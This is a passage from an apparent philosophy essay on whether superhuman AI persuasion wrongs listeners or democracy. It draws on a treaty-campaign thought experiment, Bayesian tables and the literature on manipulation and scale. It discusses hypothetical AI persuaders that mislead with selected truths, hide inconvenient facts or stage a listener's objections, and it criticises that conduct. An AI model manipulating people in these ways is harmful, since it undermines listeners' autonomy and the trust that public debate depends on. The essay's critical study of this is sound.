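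Alice's standing to raise a matter with Bertha does not depend on how well she argues. Even if she were the best moral philosopher alive, she would still be an acquaintance and would lack the standing of a close friend who argues badly. An obstetrician's role and Bertha's decision to consult her allow her to raise matters that Alice may not. An AI's skill therefore does not affect whether it has standing.

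Skill can make an existing wrong worse by increasing the damage an intrusion causes. Mitchell and Douglas point out that Bertha could ignore Alice, so Alice makes it harder, but not impossible, for her to decide autonomously. A clumsy speech would probably irritate Bertha but leave her otherwise free to think, while a superb one might settle the question in ten minutes, and she would never find out what she would have concluded by herself.

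In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, the classic argument about reasons that come too soon, Tsai (2014) holds that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of her judgement, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter that is hers to decide. Similarly, a philosophy teacher often does well to withhold her own opinion at first, so that her students can think about an idea for themselves before they hear her view.

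The skill gap complicates this argument because an AI's distrust might be accurate. Alice probably overrates herself if she thinks Bertha would reason badly without her help, but a far more capable AI could believe the same about almost anyone and be right. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, denies that being right would justify interfering. He argues that even demonstrably superior reasoning gives nobody a right to rule another person's thoughts, because the proper role of each person's reason is to run that person's own life. On this view, superior skill makes the excuse for interfering sound better, but the interference is wrong however skilled the persuader is.

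Tsai's critics disagree with him about what makes such persuasion wrong. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If so, the case is no objection to the ideal itself. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but says that it is wrong when it is contrary to the person's will. This account has a practical advantage, since a persuader can ask what someone wants. In version C, the AI could ask whether the listener would like to discuss the treaty and stop if he says no. But his permission would mean less if the AI could talk nearly anyone into saying yes, so the AI would have to ask plainly.

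Withholding reasons can also insult a listener. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) starts from the premise that trying to change someone's mind on a moral matter by giving reasons is an essential way of recognising that person's rational agency. A campaign that explained a treaty to professors but sent everyone else only a slogan would show everyone else less respect than a campaign that gave them arguments too.

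For the treaty, standing is a fairly weak objection. The outcome of a public vote affects everyone, so strangers may canvass each other about it in a way they may not about a pregnancy. The objection would be much stronger if someone used the same AI to influence private decisions. Mitchell and Douglas imagine a version of Bertha's case in which algorithms infer her situation from her online activity and show her an internet celebrity's arguments about abortion before she has sought anyone's opinion. She feels she knows this celebrity, who is in fact little more than a stranger.

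### Misleading someone with the truth

Persuaders can also use reasons to produce a false belief. In another of Mitchell and Douglas's cases, Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just walked past and seen that it is closed, but she wants him to believe it is open. She tells him that the shop normally opens at this time, that the sign in its window says so, that today is a weekday, and that several regular customers he has spoken to mentioned no unexpected closure. All of this is true and is evidence that the shop is open. Charles weighs it sensibly, concludes that the shop is open, and walks there for nothing.

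Daphne satisfies all four of their conditions for rational persuasion, yet she has deliberately induced a mistake. She needed very little skill, but she did need to know one thing that Charles didn't, because the trick would have failed if he had walked past the shop too. So a difference in knowledge, even a tiny one, can make the wrong possible.

Superior reasoning helps when the falsehood is harder to make a listener believe. Suppose the treaty's inspectors could find large data centres but not small secret ones. An AI trying to hide this could truthfully say that the treaty provides for inspection of every large site, that verification experts helped draft it, and that inspectors under other treaties have caught governments cheating. A listener might well conclude that nobody could break this treaty unnoticed. A human advocate could do the same, but would be less likely to find the combination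 of truths that misleads a careful listener.

A listener's own expertise is his main protection. Mitchell and Douglas describe a climate-change denier who gathers all the real evidence on his side and publishes nothing else. Most climate scientists would be unmoved, but a layperson might be impressed. They cite an experiment by Sander van der Linden and collaborators in which people lowered their estimates of scientific agreement after reading that 31,000 supposed scientists had signed a petition doubting human-caused climate change. When people also read that 97 per cent of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, the two messages cancelled out, although the second was much better evidence.

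Marin's reply to Mitchell and Douglas, *Toxic online environments are what makes rational persuasion...* (2024), argues that someone who hears rival reasons about a healthy diet may be unable to judge which are stronger, so that something as trivial as who spoke first decides the matter. His change of mind still counts as rational persuasion under Mitchell and Douglas's conditions, since he recognised a reason and acted on it. Recognising a reason is easier than knowing how much weight it deserves, and a very able persuader could exploit the difference. Even a professor of international law would be a layperson about a treaty compared with a persuader that knew enough.

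Breakey considers a more sympathetic persuader, who believes what she is arguing for. Anna is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows of certain true facts about fetal development that he would take as reasons against her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she leaves them out to save him from the error. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and his definition has five conditions:

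1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of something true that he might regard as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention it, for fear that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Breakey argues that Anna fails to respect Bob's consent, because the tactic works only while he doesn't know about it. Anna also puts her reasoning in place of his on a question he is entitled to settle himself. And she leaves him with a fragile belief. If he later comes across the missing facts, he will have no answer to them and may stop trusting her on other subjects.

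The definition allows ordinary advocacy. A persuader may emphasise her strongest points or run out of time, and she has no duty to search her memory for evidence against her own case. If she is openly an advocate, like a politician or a salesperson, the listener should expect a one-sided case and can look elsewhere for the other side. Since the treaty campaign announces its aim, it probably fails the fifth condition in every version and so does not count as rational manipulation.

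These excuses are weaker for an AI than for a human. The volunteer in version A leaves out many inconvenient facts because she has never heard of them. A far more knowledgeable persuader knows these facts and may be able to tell which ones would trouble this particular listener, so many more of its omissions are deliberate. Its promise to answer objections truthfully also helps a listener less if they don't know enough to raise them.

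The effect of disclosure may also fade during the conversation. Breakey warns that a persuader may think her role as an advocate is obvious when the listener has reason to think otherwise. Many people use AI systems as reference works, so when one answers every question patiently and in detail, a listener may easily forget that it announced a purpose ten minutes earlier. The campaign could prevent this by having the AI volunteer the best arguments against the treaty, though it would persuade fewer people.

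Primary school teachers sometimes leave things out for children's own good, but that does not clearly justify a superhuman persuader in doing the same to adults. Breakey accepts that teachers sometimes exclude material because it would lead children to false beliefs, but he connects many such cases with an authority that both sides acknowledge. An adult whom a campaign contacts about a vote has acknowledged no such authority. Nor would it help if the AI were always right, since Breakey says that even an infallible persuader can fail to respect a listener's consent and autonomy.

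### Persuasion that runs in one direction

The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is disrespectful because it lacks reciprocity. In a passage that Mitchell and Douglas quote, she says that the manipulator treats his victim as "a character in his plot". An equal's plans could affect the manipulator's own in ways he had not arranged. Patricia Greenspan similarly argues that manipulation sets up unfair terms of social exchange. Both describe a relationship between two people, which an account of the listener's thinking alone could miss.

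The one-sidedness of version C comes from the persuader's assignment, not from superior skill. After 14 minutes the listener may have a new opinion about the treaty, but nothing he says will lead the campaign to change its position. The same is true when a human canvasser works from a script, even if the householder is the better debater.

Skill produces another imbalance, because a listener will rarely raise a point that a far more capable AI hasn't already considered. That alone seems harmless. A professor may hear the same objection from new students every year, and she doesn't disrespect them by having an answer ready, as long as she would listen to a better objection. Reciprocity requires her to be willing to learn from them, even if she rarely does. The listener also knows things about his own life that the AI does not, such as how the treaty would affect his job.

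An AI's ability to predict the listener's objections is more troubling. Suppose it arranges the conversation so that he raises each objection just when the answer will impress him most. He thinks he is contributing to a discussion, but the AI is using his objections as cues. This comes very close to Buss's description, and a persuader no more skilled than the listener could not do it reliably, so it is a good candidate for a wrong that superior skill creates.

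Still, good teachers also predict where their pupils will stumble and plan lessons around it. The teacher wants the pupil to understand, so if the pupil gives an unexpected answer that turns out to be right, the lesson has gone well. The campaign's AI predicts the listener's responses in order to bring him to an answer it has already chosen. The combination of great insight and a fixed conclusion makes the listener's reasoning part of someone else's plan. A persuader with the same insight that was willing to change its conclusion in response to a good objection would be much more like the teacher.

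### An irresistible proof and an irresistible advocate

Perhaps the plainest worry about version C is that the listener has no real chance of resisting. This worry fits a standard assumption in ethics, described in *Rational Persuasion, Effort and 'Easy Resistibility'* (2025), that permissible influence must be wholly or largely non-controlling. Put another way, there is a pro tanto reason against using any influence that is not easily resistible. On the dominant account, an influence is easily resistible if resisting it doesn't take too much effort.

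On that account, the AI could wrong a listener simply by being better at giving reasons. A clumsy advocate's arguments are easy to dismiss, but the AI would wrong the same listener if it gave him reasons that he could not dismiss however hard he tried.

The paper objects that, on the effort-based account, paradigm cases of rational persuasion would also be wrong. For example, Euclid proved that no finite list can contain all the prime numbers. If you multiply all the primes on a list together and add one, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. Anyone who has followed this proof will find it extremely hard to go on believing that the primes run out, but a teacher who explains it does not wrong the pupil.

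If a defender of the principle made an exception for rational persuasion, the principle would no longer apply to an AI that gives only reasons, which is the case at issue. A better response is to ask why Euclid's proof is hard to resist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Rudinow suggests that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at some supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Euclid's proof exploits no weakness, since the better someone reasons, the harder he will find it to reject. But a good reasoner should find it easier than a poor one to resist a brilliant case for something false.

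Whether the proof persuades also depends on whether its conclusion is true. If there were a largest prime, the proof would contain a mistake that a patient reader could find. He can recheck the steps later without the teacher. An irresistible advocate might have been just as persuasive for the other side, and her case might stop convincing the listener soon after she leaves. An AI that wins because the listener is too tired to continue is an extreme example, since he would have given in to any conclusion.

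This suggests a better principle, which is that an influence should be easy to resist when its conclusion is false or poorly supported. A mathematician meets this principle because becoming more skilled lets her prove more theorems but never a falsehood. A persuader whose skill works equally well for truth and error violates it. Political questions can rarely be settled by proof, and the case for the treaty rests on uncertain forecasts and on values as well as facts. A listener therefore has to judge how far the strength of such a case is evidence that it is right.

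### How much a convincing case should convince

The answer depends on how often the persuader can make a convincing case for something false. In a hypothetical example, a persuader argues for all of 1,000 claims, half of which are true. The listener does not know which ones are true, so he starts out 50 per cent confident in each.

| | Human advocate | Superhuman persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a convincing case if the claim is true | 60% | 95% |
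| Chance of a convincing case if the claim is false | 20% | 90% |
| Convincing cases for the 500 true claims | 300 | 475 |
| Convincing cases for the 500 false claims | 100 | 450 |
| Share of convincing cases that are for true claims | 75% | about 51% |

A listener convinced by the human persuader should be 75 per cent confident in the claim, because 300 of her 400 convincing cases are for true claims. If the superhuman AI convinces him, he should be only about 51 per cent confident, even if its case sounds better than any he has ever heard, because he would have heard one nearly as good if the claim had been false.

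A listener who reacts to the AI as he would to a human will end up at 75 per cent, 24 percentage points higher than he should. He may have understood every sentence and checked that each was true, but he has given the case as a whole too much weight. The skill gap causes this mistake, since the same reaction to the human advocate would have been right. This is the clearest way superior skill can lead someone wrong through reasons alone, and Noggle's account of manipulation describes mistakes of this general kind.

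Whether the persuader has wronged the listener depends on what it knows and tells him. An AI that expects him to overreact and says nothing is taking advantage of his inexperience. One that tells him it could have argued almost as well for the other side has given him what he needs to correct for his overreaction. The treaty campaign states its aim openly, but nothing in its description requires it to say how good its persuader is, and that omission matters in version C.

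Persuasiveness includes both the ability to make true claims convincing and the ability to make false ones convincing, and in this example all of the damage comes from the second. If the AI raised the success rate for true claims from 60 to 95 per cent but left the rate for false claims at 20, a convincing case would justify about 83 per cent confidence, more than the human's does. An unconvincing case is equally strong evidence against a claim whether it comes from the human or the superhuman persuader, and should lower the listener's confidence to about 33 per cent. But the human fails on 600 of the 1,000 claims and the AI on only 75, so the listener will rarely get that evidence from the AI.

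The obvious reply is that a persuader need not argue for everything. Suppose the AI checks each claim first and argues only for those that pass. Suppose also that 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones pass, regardless of how persuasively the AI could argue for them. It would then make about 451 convincing cases for true claims and 22 or 23 for false ones. A listener who knew about this policy could be about 95 per cent confident in a claim after hearing a convincing case for it, far more than after hearing the human. A superhuman persuader known to argue only for well-supported claims would therefore be an excellent guide.

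The policy restores the value of the signal, but the listener could be 95 per cent confident as soon as he learned that the AI was willing to argue for the claim, before hearing the argument. He is relying on the AI's judgement and honesty, much as a patient relies on a doctor. That can be reasonable, but he needs grounds for trust that don't come from the AI, which could presumably make a convincing case for its own reliability whether or not it was reliable. Its record on questions that other people have since settled would help, and so would outside inspection.

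The reply is also stronger for advisers than for campaigners. The AI in version C has the job of promoting one treaty, and would presumably have promoted it even if the evidence had been worse. Its advocacy is therefore no evidence for the treaty, unless the campaign's organisers chose their side by a careful check and would abandon it if the check came out differently.

The blogger Scott Alexander described the listener's side of this problem in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019). As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed equally so, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading several other cranks, whose theories were about as convincing as Velikovsky's and could not all be true. He decided to believe professional archaeologists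 and to ignore arguments in that field, however good they sounded. If false arguments sound exactly as convincing as true ones, he reasons, then an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence that it is true, and the listener should keep his original belief. A listener facing the superhuman persuader in the table is in nearly the same situation.

Alexander's story also suggests that hearing both sides doesn't necessarily protect a listener. Each new reply convinced him again, because he couldn't judge any of them. He regards the refusal to listen as a useful safeguard and thinks most people are right to use it most of the time, though he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He thinks people who never learn to ignore strange arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that something everybody believes is false.

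Deller's *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* extends the problem from a few notorious subjects to argument in general. Deller starts from two premises: that AI will far exceed human persuasive ability within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI out-persuades elite debaters in text already gives the first premise some support. Deller argues that if both premises hold, the prevalence of persuasive AI arguments will produce "pervasive undercutting defeat".

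An undercutting defeater removes the support that evidence gives to a belief without providing evidence that the belief is false. If a wall looks red and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you no longer have much reason to think the wall is red, but you have no new reason to think it isn't. Similarly, someone who learns that a persuader could have made almost anything convincing loses much of his reason to believe the persuader's conclusion, but gains no reason to believe the opposite. Deller also expects persuasive AI to intensify motivated reasoning. A person who already wants to believe something could ask the AI for a brilliant case in its favour.

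Alexander could trust archaeologists because their conclusions did not depend on how well they argued with him. That becomes harder if experts also form their beliefs partly through arguments they can no longer trust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the related possibility that people will respond to super-persuasive AI by becoming stubborn and sceptical of all arguments. They would then avoid being misled but lose much of the help that AI could give them in reasoning well. The honest volunteer in version A would suffer too, as listeners grew wary of anyone who made a good case. These effects require persuasive AI to be common, so a single conversation like version C would hardly produce them.

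Undercutting defeat also leaves some of the listener's evidence intact. If the AI tells him that the treaty allows inspectors to enter a site at a day's notice, he can look up the clause, and the AI's skill gives him no reason to doubt what he finds there. But the AI chose which clause to mention, and he won't learn what it left out by checking that clause.

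## Arguments that reaching a whole population adds a wrong

In version B of the treaty campaign, software holds 50 million conversations that are no better than the volunteer's. If the campaign does something wrong that she doesn't, the reason must be its reach. But each listener hears the same things her listeners hear, so critics of scale tend to look for the wrong in the campaign's effect on society rather than in the individual conversations.

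In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) explain how reaching a whole population changes the kind of objection a critic is making to systems that collect people's data and use it to target messages at them. An objection is interactional if it concerns what one party does to another. It rests on a claim that someone has simply as a person, whether or not anybody else supports it. An objection is structural if it concerns the combined effect of all the interactions, such as a lopsided distribution of power or a harm that is large in total but trivial for each person. Benn and Lazar hold that no individual has a free-standing claim to one distribution of power over another.

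They compare abolitionists with campaigners for national self-determination. Abolitionists needed supporters to win, but slavery wronged the enslaved even where nobody else objected. Self-determination, however, loses its point if the nation doesn't want it. Structural objections to influence are like claims to self-determination, because a society has to decide together how much reach to allow one persuader. A listener the treaty campaign lied to could demand an apology whatever his neighbours thought, but a citizen who only thinks the campaign is too big has to win the neighbours over.

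### Small odds, large totals

Benn and Lazar's main example of a harm that appears only in aggregate is "stochastic manipulation", in which each attempt is unlikely to change its target's behaviour, but together the attempts change the behaviour of the group. They use "manipulation" to mean influence that undermines someone's power to decide, for instance by preying on emotions or cognitive biases, and they don't require it to be hidden. They thought online advertising had little effect on any one person, but even a fraction of a percentage point can decide a close vote.

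The philosopher Christiano, in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, has a similar notion. His "objective manipulation" exploits flaws in people's reasoning, and the manipulator aims it at a crowd, content if only a few succumb. He illustrates the arithmetic with online bookselling. If a recommendation makes each of 10 million customers 0.1 per cent more likely to buy, the shop sells 10,000 extra books. (Christiano writes .001 per cent, which would give only 100.)

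Suppose the treaty campaign's appeal to the children's future overstates the danger, and the overstatement wins over one listener in a thousand who would otherwise have said no. The volunteer in version A has about a three in four chance of gaining nobody this way from her 300 conversations, so she might as well drop the overstatement and spend the time on inspections. In version B the same overstatement wins over around 50,000 people. So scale can give a campaigner a reason to use a trick that hardly ever works, without changing the trick itself.

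### One listener or nine hundred

Benn and Lazar think none of those 50,000 people has a serious complaint, because the chance of success with any one of them was so low. Suppose one persuader tries to manipulate a single listener, with a 0.9 chance of success, and another tries to manipulate 900 listeners, with a 0.001 chance of success for each.

| | One listener | 900 listeners |
|---|---|---|
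| Risk to each listener | 90% | 0.1% |
| Average number manipulated | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that every attempt fails | 10% | 41% |
| Chance of manipulating two or more | 0% | 23% |

On average, the two persuaders do the same amount of manipulating. Benn and Lazar nevertheless think that someone manipulated among the 900 has a weaker complaint than the single listener, even though both have lost the same control over their own minds. They argue that a persuader shows the victim less disrespect when the attempt is unlikely to work than when it is almost certain to.

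The idea comes from Lazar's *Risky Killing* (2017). A demolition worker, Allie, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who is trapped inside. In one version, she had good reason to think the building was empty and put the chance of anyone being there at 0.01. In the other, she had heard a voice, which might have been a television, and put the chance at 0.8. Bruce dies either way, but Lazar holds that Allie wrongs him more gravely if she heard the voice.

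Lazar supports this with a calculation. *B* is the commercial value of clearing the site, which Allie is sure to get, and *V* is the value of not killing an innocent person. If she goes ahead at a risk of 0.8, she shows that she values *B* at 0.8*V* or more, so avoiding the death is worth at most 1.25 times the profit to her. At a risk of 0.01, it could be worth up to 100 times the profit. Lazar also argues that Bruce is less secure if Allie proceeds after hearing the voice. She reveals that she would proceed at any risk up to 0.8, so his life depends more on luck.

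Benn and Lazar also use a reductio to argue that, in cases of manipulation, the unlucky listener among the 900 has a weaker complaint than the single listener, whom the persuader was almost certain to manipulate, and did. Suppose the two complaints were equally grave. The persuader treated the other 899 exactly as she treated the unlucky listener, and a failed attempt at a wrong, they say, is not much less wrong than a successful one. Each of the 899 would then have nearly as grave a complaint as the single listener, which is absurd.

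The step about failed attempts is the weak one. The unlucky listener has lost something that the 899 have kept, and if that loss matters a lot, his complaint can be serious even though theirs are minor.

The comparison with Allie is also weaker than it looks. She gets her cleared site whether or not anyone dies, and she would rather nobody did, whereas the manipulator gains only if the manipulation works. If it works with probability *p*, her expected gain is *p* times the value of a convert, and the listener's expected harm is *p* times the harm of being manipulated. The ratio of gain to harm is therefore the same at any *p*, and going ahead shows the same low regard for him at 0.001 as at 0.9. Her low odds don't come from restraint either, since she would be delighted to learn that they had risen to 0.9, while Allie might well have stopped if she had heard a voice. Low odds therefore look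 more like evidence of a weak technique than of respect for the listener, though Lazar would presumably resist this argument, because he defends extending his principle to intentional killing.

Before the event, each of the 900 does have less to complain about, since anyone would rather face a risk of one in a thousand than one of nine in ten. But small risks add up when someone keeps imposing them. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, points out a tension between two common beliefs: that it is wrong to cure any number of headaches instead of saving a life, and that it is fine to run a tiny risk of killing someone to cure his headache. Anyone who keeps taking the tiny risk will probably end up trading a life for headaches. A campaigner who dismisses a one-in-a-thousand risk to each listener has the same problem when there are 50 million listeners.

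None of this distinguishes version B from version A, since the volunteer's listeners face the same odds as the software's. A bigger audience only multiplies whatever wrong the overstatement does, so this argument amounts only to the aggravation claim.

### Manipulation or power

In a version of the case without the overstatement, the software gives its 50 million listeners only accurate reasons and still wins over one in twenty, or 2.5 million people. Anyone who was uneasy about one organisation shifting a national vote will probably still be uneasy, even though the software no longer manipulates anyone.

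The test also works in reverse. Suppose the overstatement is restored, but the conversations are divided among thousands of small groups that hold every possible view of the treaty and all exaggerate. Individual listeners are as badly off as before, perhaps worse, but no one group has much influence over the result. The manipulation therefore remains even though the worry about power has gone. Benn and Lazar more or less accept this. They say their central concern is the power that small groups gain over whole populations, more than what happens to the people whose decisions change. Calling the problem "manipulation" then makes their objection sound more concerned with harm to individuals than it is.

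They do have one argument that a group can itself be the victim, which is that stochastic manipulation exploits the difficulty people have in coordinating. Suppose a candidate's backers secretly pay for truthful advertisements for a third candidate, in order to split the opposing vote. This may be an example, because every voter who responds has responded to good reasons, yet the majority ends up with the winner it least wanted. The backers seem to have manipulated the electorate without manipulating any voter. But their plan worked by playing voters off against one another, whereas version B makes the same request of everybody, with the reasons given.

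Benn and Lazar also worry about trust between citizens, since people tend to think that others are easier to influence than they are themselves. They compare the result to living among the Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica*, robots that pass for human until someone reprograms them. A few hidden Cylons would spoil public debate, because nobody could be sure that an opponent was open to argument. Reach therefore matters even if the persuasion barely works. Nobody would dismiss a supporter of the treaty because a volunteer had canvassed the neighbourhood, but after 50 million automated conversations, opponents could dismiss every supporter as someone the software had persuaded, including those who had held the view for years. The campaign could reduce this suspicion by publishing its success rate. Benn and Lazar complain that the technology companies know how well their influence works but don't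 tell anyone else.

### The marketplace of arguments

The philosopher McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, frames the objection about power in terms of the arguments available to people. Hardly anyone can come up with all the good arguments on a question alone, so people depend on a "marketplace of arguments" supplied by friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks. Ideally, this marketplace offers a fair sample, with the main arguments on every side and weaker ones in proportion. Supplying arguments has always taken human time and labour, which has limited how much of the marketplace anyone could fill.

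AI removes that limit for whoever controls it. McKenna adds that only a few companies have the money, infrastructure and expertise to build the most capable systems. They could flood the marketplace with what he calls "arguers for hire", systems that will argue any side on request, as the Sophists of ancient Greece supposedly did. Even if the arguments were genuine and the companies believed the conclusions, he argues, the companies would still decide which arguments most people come across.

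The campaign could mislead citizens using only sound arguments. Suppose there are twenty good arguments for the treaty and twenty against, and the campaign repeats its twenty until a typical citizen hears them ninety-nine times as often as the others. He will naturally think the case for the treaty is stronger than it is, because in an ordinary debate the better case tends to come up more often. Inspecting transcripts would not reveal the problem, because no single conversation misled him.

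McKenna assumed that AI is only about as persuasive as people, and thought it might never be much more so because humans are naturally wary of anyone who tries to influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI beats expert human persuaders in text, which makes the assumption out of date and weakens his reassurance about human wariness. But his argument about the marketplace does not need the assumption. He adopted the assumption as a concession to sceptics, to show that the quantity of argument and the control over it would be worrying even if the quality were ordinary. Version B makes the same assumption. A more persuasive AI makes the problem worse, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion.

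The argument is weaker on the question of who would dominate. A treaty campaign can pay to use a model instead of building one, and so can its opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, widely available persuasion might help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. But they point out that even if all users had equal access, suppliers could still decide which positions their models will argue for. If every campaign in the country rents from the same three companies, those companies have something like a veto over the debate, even if they price access fairly.

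McKenna thinks rules about proper use would not settle the matter either. He imagines a new vaccine that has passed the regulators' checks. Herd immunity requires at least 95 per cent of people to take it, so public health officials use persuasive AI to win over the hesitant. Suppose everyone had agreed beforehand that such tools are acceptable for spreading true conclusions by sound arguments. People who think the vaccine's risks exceed its benefits would deny that the officials had met these conditions, and might campaign against the AI as well as the vaccine. To apply the rule, someone would still have to decide what is true.

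That is a good reason to prefer rules that people can apply without first agreeing about vaccines, such as disclosure of who is paying or equal terms for both sides, but it doesn't show that the officials did anything wrong. If the vaccine is as good as they think, the people they persuaded are better off, and the doubters' suspicion is a harm to weigh against the lives saved.

### What the other listeners hear

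So far, scale has not changed any one listener's situation, but it can if the campaign tells different people different things.

Claudia Mills described the ordinary political version in 1995, using the example of a politician who talks about jobs in a blue-collar neighbourhood and doesn't mention his support for gay rights, which the conservative voters there would dislike. He tells a gay and lesbian lobbying group about that support, but not about his plan to cut government money for AIDS research. He announces the cuts at a rally of Citizens Against the Deficit. Mills thinks this is acceptable, because nobody can cover every policy at every event and it is reasonable to focus on what each audience cares about most.

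Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician leaves subjects out because they would lose him votes, not because his audiences don't care about them. The conservative voters may care as much about gay rights as about jobs, and the lobbying group certainly cares about AIDS research. Each audience may infer that he has nothing important to say about the subjects he omits, and each has to choose without information that he knows it would want.

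Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, considers a version of the case without hypocrisy. His candidate, Peter, uses only honest, well-supported arguments, but algorithms show each voter only the ones likely to persuade them. Mitchell explains what is wrong with this using the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. Listeners normally assume that speakers follow this rule. If someone gives a driver directions to the station and doesn't mention that the last road is one-way, the driver will assume he can get through. Peter's voters likewise assume they have seen more or less all of his arguments.

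The obvious defence is brevity, which Grice also recommends. Mitchell answers that online campaigns constantly repeat themselves. Peter sends each voter enough messages to set out all his arguments, but uses them to repeat the same few. A better defence would use Grice's point that speakers can openly opt out of a rule. If Peter said "these are the reasons I thought would interest you, and the rest are here", he would not mislead anyone.

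A speaker can tailor a message to as few as two rallies, but scale helps conceal the tailoring. A reporter could follow Mills's politician to all three events and print the contrast, whereas nobody can sit in on 50 million private conversations. Suppose the treaty software tells a warehouse worker that the treaty would slow the automation of his job, and tells the warehouse's owner that every AI product he now uses would stay legal. Both statements may be true, and each man would like to know about the other's conversation. Benn and Lazar regard persuasion as suspect when it depends on hiding a fact that would weaken it, and that someone else heard a different pitch is often such a fact.

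Version B avoids this objection because it involves no tailoring. A tailored campaign could largely meet it by publishing all its arguments in one place and stating which groups received each one.

### Five friends and one source

Even an untailored campaign can change the value of what a listener hears from other people. Say he is undecided about a treaty and asks five friends, each of whom is right about such questions 70 per cent of the time, and all five favour it.

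If the friends made up their minds independently, each one's support multiplies the odds that the treaty is a good idea by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Starting from even odds, five friends bring the odds to (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99 per cent. But if all five are repeating one source that is right 70 per cent of the time, he has heard a single opinion five times, and the odds are only about 2.3 to 1, or 70 per cent. If he has already heard from that source himself, his friends' support gives him no further evidence.

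He has no easy way to tell which situation he is in, since his friends sound the same in both and may sincerely think they reached the view unaided. In version A he can safely ignore the problem because the volunteer is unlikely to have spoken to any of his friends, whereas in version B she has, in effect, spoken to them all. Reach alone therefore changes his position, even though his own conversation with her is the same in both versions.

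The size of the change depends on how many people the campaign has persuaded. Suppose that 20 million of the 50 million listeners already supported the treaty and the software persuades 2.5 million more. Only one supporter in nine is then a convert. If the five friends are a random draw from the supporters, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the campaign persuaded at most one of them, so their agreement is still nearly as strong evidence as before. The odds would fall all the way to 2.3 to 1 only if a single source had produced practically everyone's opinion.

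People who hear the same argument can also judge it independently. Five mathematicians who learned Euclid's proof from one textbook still count as five checks on it if each would have noticed a mistake. If one friend works in a data centre and another has negotiated treaties, and each tested the campaign's case against what they knew, they keep much of their independence. They lose it to the extent that they accepted the software's claims without checking them.

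A system that people consult about everything therefore poses a greater danger than a campaign about one treaty. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of epistemic "monocultures", in which reliance on AI leads a society to gather information, frame problems and weigh evidence in the same few ways. It also describes a loop in which one AI system reports a news story and other AI systems repeat and spread it. Someone who checked the story against a second system would then find it confirmed, even though the second system had got it from the first.

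Other people supply objections as well as opinions. Christiano observes that most of us rely on a network of better-informed people, rather than our own understanding, to protect us from bad medical advice, and that citizens depend on such networks in politics too. A listener who can't fault the treaty's inspection scheme may still hear from someone who can. McKenna makes a related point using John Stuart Mill's view that a person who knows only his own side of a case knows little even of that side. McKenna says that Mill probably asks too much of individuals, but that something has gone badly wrong if nobody in a society can explain the other side.

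A campaign that reaches a whole population threatens the protection that informed objectors provide only if it also has a very high success rate. Suppose a hundred people in the country know enough about inspections to spot a flaw in the scheme. The volunteer will probably never meet one of them. The software in version B talks to all hundred, but at a success rate of one in twenty it persuades only five, and the other ninety-five can still write to the newspapers. If it persuaded ninety-nine, the public would depend on the one remaining objector, who might be busy, shy or wrong. The worry about losing objectors therefore has far more force against a version D with an extraordinarily skilled AI than against version B.

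### Persuading many people as the business of democracy

The simplest reply to all these arguments is that the purpose of democratic politics is to persuade large numbers of people. The suffragists wanted to change the minds of whole countries. A referendum campaign that avoided reaching most voters would fail at its job and leave those voters less informed. If giving good reasons to one person is permissible, it would be strange if it became wrong above some particular number of people.

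The reply is right about the number of listeners, but it leaves out how many people must agree to do the persuading. If a mass movement's 167,000 volunteers each held 300 conversations, they would reach the same 50 million people as version B with the same words and win the same 2.5 million converts. Few would object to the movement, so the number of listeners can't be what makes version B wrong. But version B's software needs only its operator's agreement, while the movement would first have to persuade 167,000 people to give up about 70 hours each, and any of them could quit if they came to think the treaty a mistake.

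Television advertising has long let a few people with money address a nation, and volunteering favours people with time to spare. Black (2024), in *AI and Democratic Equality*, lists free time and what she calls epistemic resources among the resources that citizens need in fair shares to take part as equals. A single parent with two jobs may find it easier to help pay for software than to spend 70 hours canvassing door to door.

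Still, the comparison suggests that the issue is how equally people can make themselves heard. Christiano starts from the principle that citizens should have equal shares of effective political power, and that inequality is defensible only if it leaves the less powerful with more power than they would otherwise have. He thinks that where everyone already has a vote and freedom of speech, differences in power are mostly differences in informational power, which includes the ability to spread one's message and to judge the messages one receives.

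Richer people tend to have both advantages. Christiano cites the usual view that most campaign funding in the United States comes from the top tenth of earners, whose interests differ on average from other people's. He explains the difference in judgement with a simple model of employers and employees. People collect information only until the next piece isn't worth the effort, so a lot depends on what they learn without trying. Employers learn about law and politics at work and from friends who do similar work. Employees who only follow orders learn much less on the job, through no fault or lack of intelligence, and so are easier to sway with messages that merely grab attention. A group with both advantages is well placed to manipulate the rest.

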